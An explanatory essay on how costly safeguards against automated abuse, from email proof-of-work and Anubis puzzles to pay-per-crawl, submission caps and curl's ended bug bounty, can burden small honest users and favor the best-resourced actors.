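# Costly safeguards against AI abuse and how they can concentrate power

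## How a costly safeguard can favor the best resourced

A costly safeguard deters abuse by making an activity require more money, computing, time or paperwork. Examples include fees for sending messages, puzzles that some websites make a visitor's browser solve before a page loads, audits that a government may demand before a product ships, and licenses that some laws require of firms above a certain size. AI has made such defenses more attractive because software can now write, click and submit more than any human staff could check item by item. With a costly safeguard, the operator doesn't have to judge each item, because anyone who finds the requirement too burdensome gives up.

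A price may drive away the wrong people, because many abusers can afford it and many honest users can't. A high enough price removes small honest users and leaves the best-resourced actors, meaning the firms, states or individuals with the most money, computing power, staff and political access. If the safeguard itself gives those actors a lasting advantage over smaller rivals or newcomers, the result is entrenchment.

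In February 2023, Twitter's owner, Elon Musk, was about to end free access to its API (application programming interface), which outside software uses to read and post on the social network, now called X. He said the free API was being abused because, with no cost or identity check, anyone could easily run 100,000 bots. He suggested charging about $100 a month, according to Fox Business in *Elon Musk says Twitter's free API is 'being abused badly'*. A month later, *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (Stokel-Walker, 2023), published in WIRED, reported a price of $42,000 a month. It noted that academics had relied on the free access and that more than 17,500 papers since 2020 had drawn on the platform's data. A well-funded manipulation campaign might be able to pay $504,000 a year, but few university departments could.

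X also sells a blue tick that marks an account as "verified". In December 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, fined the company €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) summarizes the Commission's view that anyone can pay for the tick without a meaningful check by the company. Regulators said the tick could expose users to scams, Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department moved to support it. The Commission also faulted X for denying researchers access to public data. This undermined research into several systemic risks in the EU, according to a note by the European Audiovisual Observatory, also titled *European Commission fines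 X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X's prices therefore shut out researchers but let anyone who paid, including scammers, get the tick.

### Pricing email by computation

The idea of requiring computing work to deter abuse comes from the fight against junk email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer should solve a moderately hard calculation for every message. They preferred this to a law against unsolicited messages, which would be hard to define, and to real postage, which would burden letters between friends. A person sending one message would barely notice the calculation, but a firm sending a million would need a great many machines.

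The sender's mail program compresses the message, the time and the recipient's address with a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable string. It then computes a "pricing function" of that string and attaches the answer. The recipient's program checks the answer and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is stale. In Dwork and Naor's example, the answer takes ten seconds to compute and a hundredth of a second to check. Their simplest candidate for the function is the square root modulo a large prime number. For a prime of 1,024 bits, known methods of finding the root need about a thousand multiplications, while checking it takes one. Computer scientists now use the term proof-of-work for puzzles like this, which take a lot of computation to solve and very little to check.

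Dwork and Naor also required that the function resist amortization, meaning that computing a thousand answers should take about a thousand times as much work as computing one. They warned against a candidate based on picking numbers from a list that add up to a given total, because a bulk mailer could prepare once and then solve each further puzzle with little work, so the heaviest senders would have done the least work per message.

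Dwork and Naor's original proposal already included an authority that could grant exceptions for welcome bulk mail, such as a call for papers from a scientific conference. This "pricing authority" holds a shortcut, a piece of secret information that makes the function easy to compute. It shares the secret with trusted agents and charges bulk mailers whatever fee it chooses. Recipients can also keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail doesn't require the computation.

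In 1997 the cryptographer Adam Back, unaware of Dwork and Naor's work, proposed a simpler scheme. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes a puzzle in which the sender searches by trial and error for a value that, hashed together with the name of the service or recipient, gives an output beginning with a set number of zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work, but checking the answer still takes a single hash. Anubis, a program that website operators use against AI scrapers, gives browsers the same kind of puzzle. Hashcash has no secret shortcut that would let someone make tokens with little work and then sell them or give them away. Back wrote that when an attacker and ordinary users compete for a busy server, each gets connections roughly in proportion to its computing power, which favors those with fast processors.

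### When a cost separates honest users from abusers

Economists had meanwhile worked out when paying a cost reveals something about the payer. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) models an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. A productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Education does not raise anyone's output in this model, but *y* units of it cost an unproductive worker *y* and a productive worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units and 1 to everyone else.

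A less productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\** with the education and 1 without it, and so abstains whenever *y\** is above 1. A productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2 with the education and so gets it whenever *y\** is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly. A requirement of 1.9 sorts them no better than 1.1 and wastes more of the productive workers' effort, which is a good reason to keep any safeguard's burden near the lowest level that works.

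Spence then assumes that education is equally costly for both groups. Everyone may now get it because employers expect it, even though it no longer helps them tell the groups apart. A safeguard can likewise become a costly requirement that honest and dishonest actors both meet out of habit.

In Spence's model the prize is the same for everybody and the cost differs. With Dwork and Naor's puzzle the cost is about the same and the prize differs, since a personal letter is worth more to its sender than one spam message is to a spammer. Either difference can do the sorting. For a safeguard that charges everyone the same, the separation condition is that the cost must lie below what the action is worth to the honest user and above what it is worth to the abuser. If *c* is the cost of one action, *v*ₕ its value to the honest user and *v*ₐ its value to the abuser, then

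*v*ₐ < *c* < *v*ₕ.

The condition leaves out whether the honest user can afford the actions. Someone who needs *n* actions and has a budget *B* must also satisfy *nc* ≤ *B*, whatever their intent.

An invented example puts numbers on it. A website charges one cent per request. A spammer who earns 0.2 cents per message stops. A company that values each page it collects at five cents continues, four cents ahead on every page. A researcher with no funding who needs ten million pages faces a bill of $100,000 and gives up, however valuable the study would have been. Now add a fraudster who makes ten cents per message, and vary the price:

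| Invented actor | Value of one request | Price of 0.1 cents | Price of 1 cent | Price of 6 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 0.2 cents | continues | stops | stops |
| Company | 5 cents | continues | continues | stops |
| Fraudster | 10 cents | continues | continues | continues |
| Researcher with no budget, 10 million pages | high, but no money | stops (bill of $10,000) | stops (bill of $100,000) | stops (bill of $600,000) |

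One cent is a fair price if the spammer is the only problem. No price would deter the fraudster and keep the company, because the fraudster would pay more than the company. Any price above zero excludes the researcher.

The researcher's difficulty is general, as Tokarski (2024) proved in *Equitable screening* for governments that hand out a scarce good. In his model, people deserve more of the good if they need it more or are poorer. If a rich person and a poor person are equally deserving, the rich one must therefore have the greater need. The rich person then wants the good more and minds the payment less, and will buy more of it at any price that varies with the amount. Tokarski concludes that a government using payments alone can treat equally deserving people equally only by giving everyone the same amount, which means not screening at all. That is a strict standard, and a website operator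 might accept some unfairness in return for less spam, but the unfairness would predictably favor the rich.

Email provides a test of the separation condition with real figures. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton asked how hard a puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost no more than a dollar a day, including power and connection, and assumed that spammers wanted another dollar of daily profit from each machine. At 0.1 cents per message, a price spammers had charged in the past, a machine would have to send 2,000 messages a day to bring in the two dollars. Each message's puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds to limit a machine to that number.

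They thought it more realistic that spammers would steal the computing. If spammers controlled a million infected machines, holding spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. The owners of the infected machines would supply the computing, and the spammers would spend almost nothing.

Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day outside mailing lists. The use they wanted to stop was only 4 to 8 times that, and they thought a workable scheme needed a gap of many orders of magnitude. Some honest users also send more than the average. Logs covering about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider showed that the looser limit, converted to an hourly rate, would have hindered 5% of legitimate users and the tighter one 13%. The method is to estimate what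 an action earns the abuser, allow for stolen resources, and then see which honest users the charge would hinder. The prices in this calculation are two decades old, but the method still seems right to me as a first check on any per-action charge.

In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007), Liu answered that the puzzle could work if its difficulty depended on the sender's record. Senders with a clean history would get an easy puzzle, and detected spammers a hard one. Newcomers would also get the hard one until they had sent enough legitimate mail. Liu treated newcomers this way because, in figures from the anti-spam company CipherTrust, about 30% of mail came from addresses the company had not seen before, and more than 95% of that mail was malicious. The change is sensible and probably necessary, but it makes an honest newcomer do more computation per message than an established sender.

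### Three routes to entrenchment

Liu's surcharge on newcomers wears off after a few good messages. Other advantages last, and they reach large actors by three main routes.

A fixed cost can favor large firms because it is the same whatever a firm's size or volume of activity. The burden ratio measures this effect by dividing a safeguard's cost to an actor by that actor's revenue or budget. Suppose a rule costs each firm $500,000 a year, about the price of Twitter's data access. For a firm with revenue of $5 million, the burden ratio is 10%, which may be its entire profit, while for a firm with revenue of $5 billion it is 0.01%. Some AI laws try to spare small developers with a compute threshold, which limits a rule to models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Fixed costs are also poor deterrents once an actor has paid them, since the next abusive act costs nothing extra.

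The best resourced can also benefit from lower unit costs, even when a safeguard's cost is strictly proportional to use. Laurie and Clayton noted that a puzzle taking ten seconds on a fast desktop computer of the time could take an hour or more on a handheld one. They expected spammers to buy machines that solve puzzles quickly while honest senders made do with what they owned. Dwork and Naor's rule against amortization does not prevent this, because it keeps the number of computing steps per message constant but does not fix the price of a step. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor took up a suggestion to build puzzles around memory access, because memory speeds vary much less between machines than processor speeds do. Laurie and Clayton put the resulting gap between the slowest and fastest machines at a factor of four. This reduces the advantage of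 owning faster machines, but owning more machines is still an advantage. Unit costs also differ for paperwork, since a company with its own lawyers pays less for each form than one that hires a law firm by the hour.

Finally, the best resourced can benefit from being close to whoever writes or applies the rules. Dwork and Naor's pricing authority decides who may use the shortcut and at what fee, and a large mailer has more reason and more staff to build a relationship with it than a village choir does. Over time, this can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. Hashcash avoids this problem because it has no authority to lobby, but that also means nobody can exempt a conference organizer with thousands of legitimate messages to send. A designer therefore has to decide whether sparing unusual honest users is worth creating exceptions that well-connected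 actors may learn to exploit.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may gain from a rule that costs it money, because the rule can also raise its rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors. The predatory firm loses money faster than its smaller victim and profits only later, if at all. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if they stay in the market, because higher-cost rivals produce less. The paper lists product standards and other government regulations among the ways to do this, and observes that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

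In Salop and Scheffman's model, the tactic pays if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge, at its current output, by more than it raises that firm's average cost. The $500,000 duty can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. The large firm has 50 million customers who each pay $100 a year, and the small one has 50,000 at the same price. The duty costs the large firm one cent per customer and the small firm ten dollars. If the small firm closes and the large one can then raise its price by one dollar without losing customers, it takes in an extra $50 million a year, far more than the $500,000 it spends on the duty. But where customers can easily switch or do without, the model gives the dominant firm little or no gain.

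Most of the early theory on raising rivals' costs dealt with variable costs, such as wages, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. Safeguards often impose fixed costs, which work differently. A fixed cost does not make the next customer more expensive to serve, so a small firm that survives has no new reason to raise its price. The large firm gains mainly when small firms close or when the cost of entry deters new ones. The second effect is hard to see because there is no record of firms that were never founded.

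A rule can shelter an incumbent, a firm already established in the market when the rule is introduced, from competition even if nobody intends it to. The incumbent may support the rule because it sincerely fears the harm in question. Incumbents' lobbying for a safeguard is a reason to check the burden ratios, but it is weak evidence about whether the safeguard works.

Some concentration would also have happened without the safeguard. Training the most capable AI models costs so much that most firms are out of that market before any regulator acts. If a leading model cost $1 billion to train and only five firms could pay, a required safeguard costing $500,000 would add 0.05% to the bill, and there would be five firms with or without it. The same requirement may well decide which companies survive among those that build products on top of these models, some of which have revenue of $5 million.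 The safeguard's effect is the difference between the market with it and the same market without it. Estimating that difference from real data takes some care, for example by comparing firms just above and just below a rule's size limit. The effect can also change over time. If training became a hundred times cheaper, the safeguard would add 5% to the bill and might start to matter.

### Five questions to ask of any safeguard

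1. Who pays? The person who receives the bill may pass it on, as the spammer with infected machines does. It helps to write down the burden ratio for the smallest honest actor within reach of the rule, since an average conceals exactly the cases that matter.

2. Is the cost fixed? A charge that rises with use at least spares those who do little. With a fixed charge, the designer needs an exemption or a sliding scale, and then has to ask whether an abuser can stay small on paper.

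3. Does the cost fall on abusers at all? Abusers may steal the resource, as Laurie and Clayton feared, or earn so much per act that the price is trivial. A safeguard that fails this test has only its costs to honest users to show for itself, so it is worth asking early.

4. Who decides on exceptions? Somebody holds the shortcut in most workable schemes. Published criteria, a deadline for answers and a way to appeal make it less valuable to know that person.

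5. Can a small actor meet the requirement by other means? Tokarski's paper has an encouraging second half. If a government offers a choice between paying and waiting, and waiting is cheaper for the poor while paying is cheaper for the rich, it can screen people and still treat equally deserving ones equally. The two options must lean in opposite directions, so two different fees would not do. Waiting leans toward the poor because a rich person's hour costs more, and automation weakens that assumption: a company with a thousand accounts can wait in a thousand queues at once. An alternative for small actors has to be something that money does not multiply so easily, such as a free allowance tied to one verified person or institution.

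## Charging computers for each request

AI crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to feed them to language models. To keep them out, website operators can make every visitor's computer do some work before it gets a page. The best-known tool for this is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in early 2025 after scrapers had flooded Iaso's own code server with requests. Techaro's *Anubis*, the project's front page, recommends it to sites that can't or won't use Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large part of the web. Volunteers run many such sites, and Anubis costs them almost nothing to operate.

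The puzzle is modeled on Hashcash. The server sends the visitor's browser a challenge, a string of characters. The browser adds a number to the end and hashes the result with a function called SHA-256. If the output doesn't start with enough zeros, the browser raises the number by one and tries again. It sends the first number that works back to the server, which checks it.

Anubis originally built the challenge from details the browser sends anyway, including its language settings and network address, according to Iaso's *docs/design*, a note in the project's code repository. Newer versions use random data that works only once and expires after 30 minutes, according to Mintlify's *how it works*. A visitor who passes gets a signed token, stored as a cookie, and by default sees no more puzzles on that site for a week.

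### The price of a week's access

Anubis sets its difficulty by how many zeros the hash must start with when written in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits. The default is four. Each digit is effectively random, so it is zero one time in sixteen, and a computer needs 16⁴ = 65,536 tries on average to find a hash that starts with four zeros.

In *Anubis*, a blog post from August 2025, Ormandy calculated how much computing time a crawler needs to solve the puzzles. A virtual machine from the free tier of Google's cloud could compute about two million (2²¹) hashes a second, so an average puzzle took it a thirtieth of a second. Ormandy had no count of the sites using Anubis and used the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site, as a stand-in. A week's access to that many sites takes 11,508 × 65,536 hashes, about 750 million, which the free machine can compute in six minutes. Ormandy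 concluded that the puzzle mostly restricts people who have little computing power or are trying to conserve it.

NobodyNada, a commenter on the discussion site Hacker News, objected that a crawler needs far more than one token per site. Anubis ties each token to a network address, and scrapers keep changing addresses to avoid per-address limits on page requests. Another commenter had just found more than a million requests to one site from over 500,000 addresses. That scraper would need 500,000 tokens, which would take about 4.3 hours to compute on Ormandy's machine. NobodyNada estimated the cost at about ten cents.

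The objection is right about the mechanism. The tool multiplies the cost of scraping one site by half a million, but the original cost was so small that the result is still ten cents. NobodyNada argued more modestly that the tool only has to make dodging a site's limits more expensive than respecting them. Ten cents seems unlikely to do that for a scraper in a hurry.

The weekly token also weakens Dwork and Naor's rule against amortization, because one answer gives an address a week of access, so the more pages it requests, the less computing it does per page. A scraper's total computing work depends on how many addresses it uses, and grows with the number of pages only if the site also limits pages per address.

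### What one more zero does

An operator who finds the puzzle too easy can require another zero, which multiplies the work by 16 on every device. Zakaria (2026) estimated in *Who does Anubis actually stop?* that a program written for speed computes about 50 million hashes a second and a browser about half a million. The table uses these rates and adds a hypothetical old phone that runs at a tenth of the browser's speed.

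| Leading zeros | Average hashes | Crawler's own program | Browser | Old phone (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.001 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.02 seconds | 2 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 0.3 seconds | 34 seconds | 5.6 minutes |

The crawler is a hundred times faster than the browser in every row. A puzzle requiring six zeros would drive away the phone's owner long before it became a problem for the crawler. The browser column may overstate browsers' speed. In *NGCAPTCHA*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that puts a 65,536-hash puzzle in front of an image test, and found that browsers typically took one to two seconds to solve the puzzle.

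These are averages, and the actual number of tries depends on luck. About one visitor in twenty needs more than three times the average, and about one in 150 needs more than five times. Luck evens out for a crawler solving half a million puzzles, but a person solving one may wait a long time for no apparent reason. One user complained that a ThinkPad laptop had once taken over three minutes to get into git.kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code.

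Anubis locks out honest visitors who use text-only browsers, who have turned off JavaScript (the language in which web pages run programs), or whose machines are too old for a current browser. In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Iaso admitted to being unhappy about this. Techaro also warns on its page that the tool blocks smaller scrapers and may hinder "good bots" such as the Internet Archive's, unless the operator lists them as exceptions. This is a small example of the entrenchment worry, because small research crawlers are blocked while organizations with engineers to spare adapt their crawlers to get through.

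### What website operators saw

The fullest account is *Creepy crawlies* by Ryabitsev (2026), who runs git.kernel.org. Scrapers were requesting Linux code changes one page at a time, though anyone can download the whole history with one command. Blocking their addresses worked until the requests began coming from millions of home and mobile connections, each of which made four or five requests and then stopped. Ryabitsev then put Anubis in front of everything. The scraping stopped at once and did not resume for a few months.

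Then the bots returned, solving puzzles that required four zeros. Ryabitsev raised the requirement to five, which made phones uncomfortably warm and kept the bots out for a few more months, until they solved those puzzles too. He wrote on kernel.org's social network that at six zeros only extremely patient people could use the site.

By August 2026 git.kernel.org was getting about six million requests a day for individual code changes. Anubis still turned away 66% of them, while 33% solved the puzzle. Ryabitsev guessed, on generous assumptions, that about 2% of the site's traffic was legitimate. Even if all the legitimate requests got through, they would make up only about 6% of those that passed. Serving the scrapers kept 14 to 16 of the site's 90 processor cores busy all day. But if the rejected requests would have taken as much computing to serve as the rest, scrapers would have occupied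 about half the cores without Anubis. An earlier post by Ryabitsev-Prime gave a rejection rate of only about 45%, so the figure varies a good deal.

The bots probably gave up at first because they lacked the software to solve the puzzle, since a thirtieth of a second of computing on a free machine deters nobody. Iaso's explanation was that the most common scrapers could not run JavaScript, and Iaso's design note describes the proof-of-work as a placeholder to give time to develop better ways of recognizing browsers. Once somebody had written the software, the computing required hardly mattered. In terms of the separation condition, the price was always below what a page was worth to the scraper.

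Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts open-source code, had reported the same change in August 2025. The title of moelf's Hacker News post, *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis challenges*, repeats its announcement. Codeberg already had a list of blocked address ranges, but a configuration mistake kept the list from applying to the pages behind Anubis. Once Codeberg fixed the mistake, the blocklist stopped the crawling. This kind of blocklist would not have helped Ryabitsev, because the scrapers he faced came from home connections all over the world.

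Jonathan Corbet of LWN, a Linux news site, wrote that he had never been much tempted by a tool like Anubis, because scrapers would add code to solve the puzzles and people who run scrapers on other people's computers have little reason to care about processor time.

SourceHut, another code host, put Anubis in front of parts of its service in April 2025. DeVault (2025) noted in *You cannot have our user's data* that SourceHut's terms allow automated tools to collect public information for archiving and open-access research. Anubis's puzzles can't distinguish archivists from other visitors, so an operator with such terms has to write the exceptions by hand. SourceHut later switched to a tool that doesn't use JavaScript puzzles, according to *Re*, a message to a Debian mailing list (Andy, 2025).

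None of these operators could say for certain who was behind the scrapers. Their reports therefore show that well-equipped crawlers get through, but not that the leading AI companies gained an advantage over smaller ones.

### An argument left over from spam

Much of this repeats the debate over email. In that debate, Laurie and Clayton warned about stolen machines, and Liu and L. Jean Camp proposed tying difficulty to reputation.

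The warning about stolen machines still applies. Ryabitsev describes televisions whose apps quietly rent out the owner's internet connection to scrapers. If the television also solves the puzzle, its owner pays for the electricity. Ryabitsev thought the scrapers might instead send the puzzles to a central server, in which case they would pay for the computing themselves, at the prices Ormandy calculated.

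Liu and Camp's answer suits email better than the web. A mail server that sends messages every day builds up a record, and a bad record can count against it later. A home connection that fetches five pages and leaves has no record, so their rule would treat it as a newcomer and give it the hard puzzle, along with everyone else reading the site for the first time. Reputation works better on sites where regular users log in, because an account has a history.

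### Making AI agents spend tokens

*Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different kind of puzzle, aimed at the language model that every AI agent needs. These word puzzles make the model generate a lot of text before the agent may enter a site. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so long reasoning costs money.

A language model writes each puzzle from a random word and a list of subjects, with one clue for each letter of the word. The solver answers the clues, and the first letters of the answers spell the word. In an easy example, the clues include the epic about the siege of Troy and the simplest geometric figure, and the word is "isles". Harder puzzles have ten or more clues from fields such as astronomy and tectonics. A website prepares a bank of puzzles in advance and gives the agent several in a session. It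 checks each answer by comparing two strings and lets the agent in if it solves enough of them.

With the hardest puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini model used about 4,900 tokens to write the puzzles for a session, and the DeepSeek R1 model used about 46,000 to solve them. Kumar and colleagues report this as a 9.2-fold asymmetry, their best case, and the average across the reasoning models they tested was 6.4. A hash puzzle is far more lopsided, since the visitor computes 65,536 hashes on average and the server computes one. If solving a puzzle takes only six to nine times as much computing as writing it, a site that wrote a fresh puzzle for every request would do a noticeable fraction of the computing it required of its visitors. It can reuse old puzzles, but then scrapers can store the answers.

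The team also asked ten people to try to pass the gate. Two got in without internet access and six with it, and the average time was at least 11 minutes. Agents using a browser succeeded ten times out of ten, in 2 minutes 35 seconds with o3-mini and 4 minutes 50 seconds with the stronger o3. Agents that connected directly through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to call outside services, took 30 seconds with o3-mini and 17 seconds with o3. The team wanted a gate that nobody could pass cheaply by hiring people, and this one met that goal, but human visitors need another way in, such as logging in.

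They also required that the gate not unduly penalize legitimate agents with few resources. Their puzzles partly meet this requirement, because they consist only of text and a site can adjust the difficulty. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, however, o3 answered 61% correctly, GPT-4o 37%, and Gemma 3-4b, a small model that can run on a laptop, 4%. At those rates, o3 needs fewer than two attempts on average to solve one puzzle, and the small model needs 25. Giving the small model examples raised its score only to 9%. An operator can make the gate easy enough for a small model, but then large models can pass it with almost no effort. All of these models are old by now, and current ones would probably find the puzzles much easier.

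Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that running such gates is expensive for small sites and would concentrate deployment among larger organizations. They expect firms such as language-model providers to maintain the puzzle banks and sell access to them. Companies whose agents crowd the web could then also sell websites protection from those agents.

### Charging money for each page

A website can charge crawlers money instead of making them solve a puzzle. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a service called pay per crawl, which lets a site's owner allow, block or charge each crawler. A crawler that hasn't agreed to pay receives a price and the code 402, which web standards reserve for "payment required". If it accepts, it repeats the request with its agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. Unlike proof-of-work, which uses electricity without earning the site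 anything, this gives the site some money toward the cost of serving the crawler.

A fixed charge per request burdens small organizations more than large ones. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per page, a search company that wants a billion pages owes $1 million. That is 0.01% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 50% for a start-up with revenue of $2 million. A search engine also has to keep fetching pages because they change, while an AI developer may need each page only once. The charge also shuts out researchers without funding, and an archive that tries to save everything owes more the more it saves. Chong (2026), in *Perceptual Gaps*, makes the same point about individuals, since payment shuts out people who have no spare income or no means of paying online.

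A large search engine may not have to pay even this. Publishers usually want to appear in its results, so they have good reason to let its crawler in free, but a new search engine has no readers to send them. The largest AI companies can also negotiate a single license with a big publisher, which few universities could do.

A scraper disguised as a home user doesn't pay, because the site treats it as an ordinary visitor. Unless the site can also detect bots, the charge falls on crawlers that identify themselves. Site owners can reduce this burden by giving archives and researchers free access, but someone then has to decide who qualifies at each site.

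### Four ways to spare small users

*Memory-hard puzzles* replace plain hashing with a calculation that needs a lot of memory, much like the memory-bound functions that Dwork and colleagues proposed for email. Ding and colleagues suggest such puzzles as a fairer option across devices, since they would reduce the hundredfold gap between a crawler's program and a browser. NobodyNada calculated that even with complete parity, where each puzzle took the crawler a full second, 500,000 tokens would take 138 hours of computing and cost two or three dollars. That deters more than ten cents would, but it still wouldn't stop a company that wanted the pages. The puzzles also burden honest users and websites, because a cheap phone may not have the memory to spare, and with the most common memory-hard functions the server must use as much memory to check an answer.

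*Difficulty that rises with volume or suspicion* leaves most visitors alone. Anubis can already score visitors on suspicious traits. A sample configuration in its release notes, *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, requires moderately suspicious visitors to find a hash starting with two zeros, which takes 256 attempts on average, and extremely suspicious ones to find a hash starting with four. A volunteer, rubenwardy, runs ContentDB, a library of add-ons for an open-source game platform. In *Anubis*, rubenwardy (2026) reports paying £16 a month for the server and says a commercial filtering service would almost double the bill. ContentDB uses Anubis to challenge traffic from data centers, and challenges everyone only when the server is overloaded, so 95% of visitors never see a puzzle.

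This is probably the best trade-off for a small site whose scrapers come from data centers, as rubenwardy's mostly did. It does less against scrapers on home connections, which look like the other 95%, and it inconveniences a student who runs a small crawler on a rented server. Counting requests per address has a similar weakness. The scraper with 500,000 addresses made about two requests from each and would never have reached a harder puzzle, while a university or mobile network that puts thousands of people behind one address might reach it early in the day.

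*A free first allowance* would spare light users entirely, including the owner of the old phone. The weakness is again that it would be tied to an address. If a site gave every address ten free pages a day, a scraper with 500,000 addresses could take five million free pages a day, close to the whole daily load on git.kernel.org. An allowance protects small users only if it is tied to something that a rich actor can't collect by the thousand.

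*Anonymous rate-limited tokens* try to supply that. The main design is Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published as a standard in 2024. A visitor's software generates a random number, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an issuer that has some reason to trust the visitor. The issuer signs the disguised number without learning the original. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number, and sends the number and signature to a website as a token. The site checks the signature and confirms that nobody has used the number before. Even if the site and the issuer compare records, they can't tell which visitor received that token.

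The issuer can also limit how many tokens it signs for each person. At 50 a day, a scraper that wanted a million pages in a day would need the tokens of 20,000 people, however many addresses it controlled. The old phone would only have to do a little arithmetic. Chong objects that people can share their tokens with AI agents, and a market in tokens would surely appear. But the limit caps how many tokens each person can sell, and git.kernel.org's operators were not driven to despair by one person's agent reading 50 pages a day.

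The harder problem is that the issuer has to verify that a user is a person, or at least that a device is real. Since 2022 Apple has vouched for its own devices under a version called Private Access Tokens, which lets the owner of a recent iPhone skip some bot tests that the user of an old Linux laptop still has to pass. If websites accept tokens from only a few large companies, those companies decide who can browse freely. Libraries and universities could also issue tokens, with larger allowances for archives and research crawlers, if enough websites agreed to trust their signatures.

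## Limiting floods of AI-made submissions

Software projects, paper archives and patent offices let almost anyone submit work that a person must then check. A volunteer may need hours to find out that a bug report is worthless. The effort of writing used to keep the number of submissions manageable, but AI has removed most of that effort.

arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The latest batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November figure, and trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting, as Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes. Bugcrowd, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws,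 saw its queue grow by 334% in three weeks, according to Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*.

### The rules and the honest people they exclude

Most of the examples below come from Oyama and colleagues' survey of rules. Cantina, Node.js and GitHub all use their own rules to screen reports of software flaws.

| Rule | Example | Honest people it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
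| Fee | The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth | Inventors with little money |
| Refundable deposit | Cantina keeps the deposit if a report is spam | People with no cash to stake or no bank account |
| Cap per person | arXiv accepts two new papers a month from each submitter | Productive authors who work alone |
| Track record | Node.js blocks reporters who have no score from earlier reports | Newcomers |
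| Identity check | Some platforms ask reporters to prove who they are | Residents of some countries, and people who need a pseudonym |
| Working demonstration | GitHub requires one for each reported bug | People who could prove a flaw only by exploiting it |
| Vouching | arXiv requires an existing author to endorse a new one | Researchers without contacts |

The demonstration rule has already led reviewers to reject legitimate reports. When the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, reviewers closed the cases without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. Newcomer rules vary in severity. Immunefi, another platform, limits new researchers to one report a day until it pays them for one. Node.js requires newcomers to earn a reputation elsewhere before submitting reports.

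arXiv used to accept an academic email address as sufficient qualification, but since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement, as Gault (2026) reports. An unaffiliated researcher therefore has to know somebody. In *ClawXiv*, Kornai (2026) proposes an archive that would also rely on vouching, with a fallback for people who have no contacts: about one hour of proof-of-work per paper. At the cloud prices behind NobodyNada's estimates, an hour of computing costs about two cents, so a thousand junk papers would cost some $20. The fallback is kind to outsiders but would hardly slow a spammer.

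arXiv introduced its cap in October 2026. It allows each submitter two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors was sending many poor papers and delaying everyone else's. The cap applies to whoever submits a paper and not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. A team of 200 could submit 400 papers a month this way, while a researcher working alone is limited to two. Avasthi (2026) complains that rejected papers also count toward the limit, and that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science gets published. arXiv itself calls the cap a stopgap. Most peer-review systems do even less, according to Naito, and neither check identity effectively nor limit submissions.

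### curl's bounty

The project behind curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, tried removing its reward for reporting security flaws. It had paid for these reports since April 2019 through HackerOne, a reporting platform. By September 2025, its seven-person security team was getting three or four reports a week, according to lead developer Daniel Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Many of the AI-written reports were made up. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) cites one that described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened.

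The share of vulnerability reports to curl that proved genuine fell from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a news item on LINUX.ORG.RU. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that bounty payments would stop on January 31. The project had concluded that a bounty gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

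Ending a bounty makes fake reports less rewarding without making reports more expensive to submit, so honest reporters with no money can still take part. But it drives away people who need the income. Stenberg had acknowledged months earlier that even reducing the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

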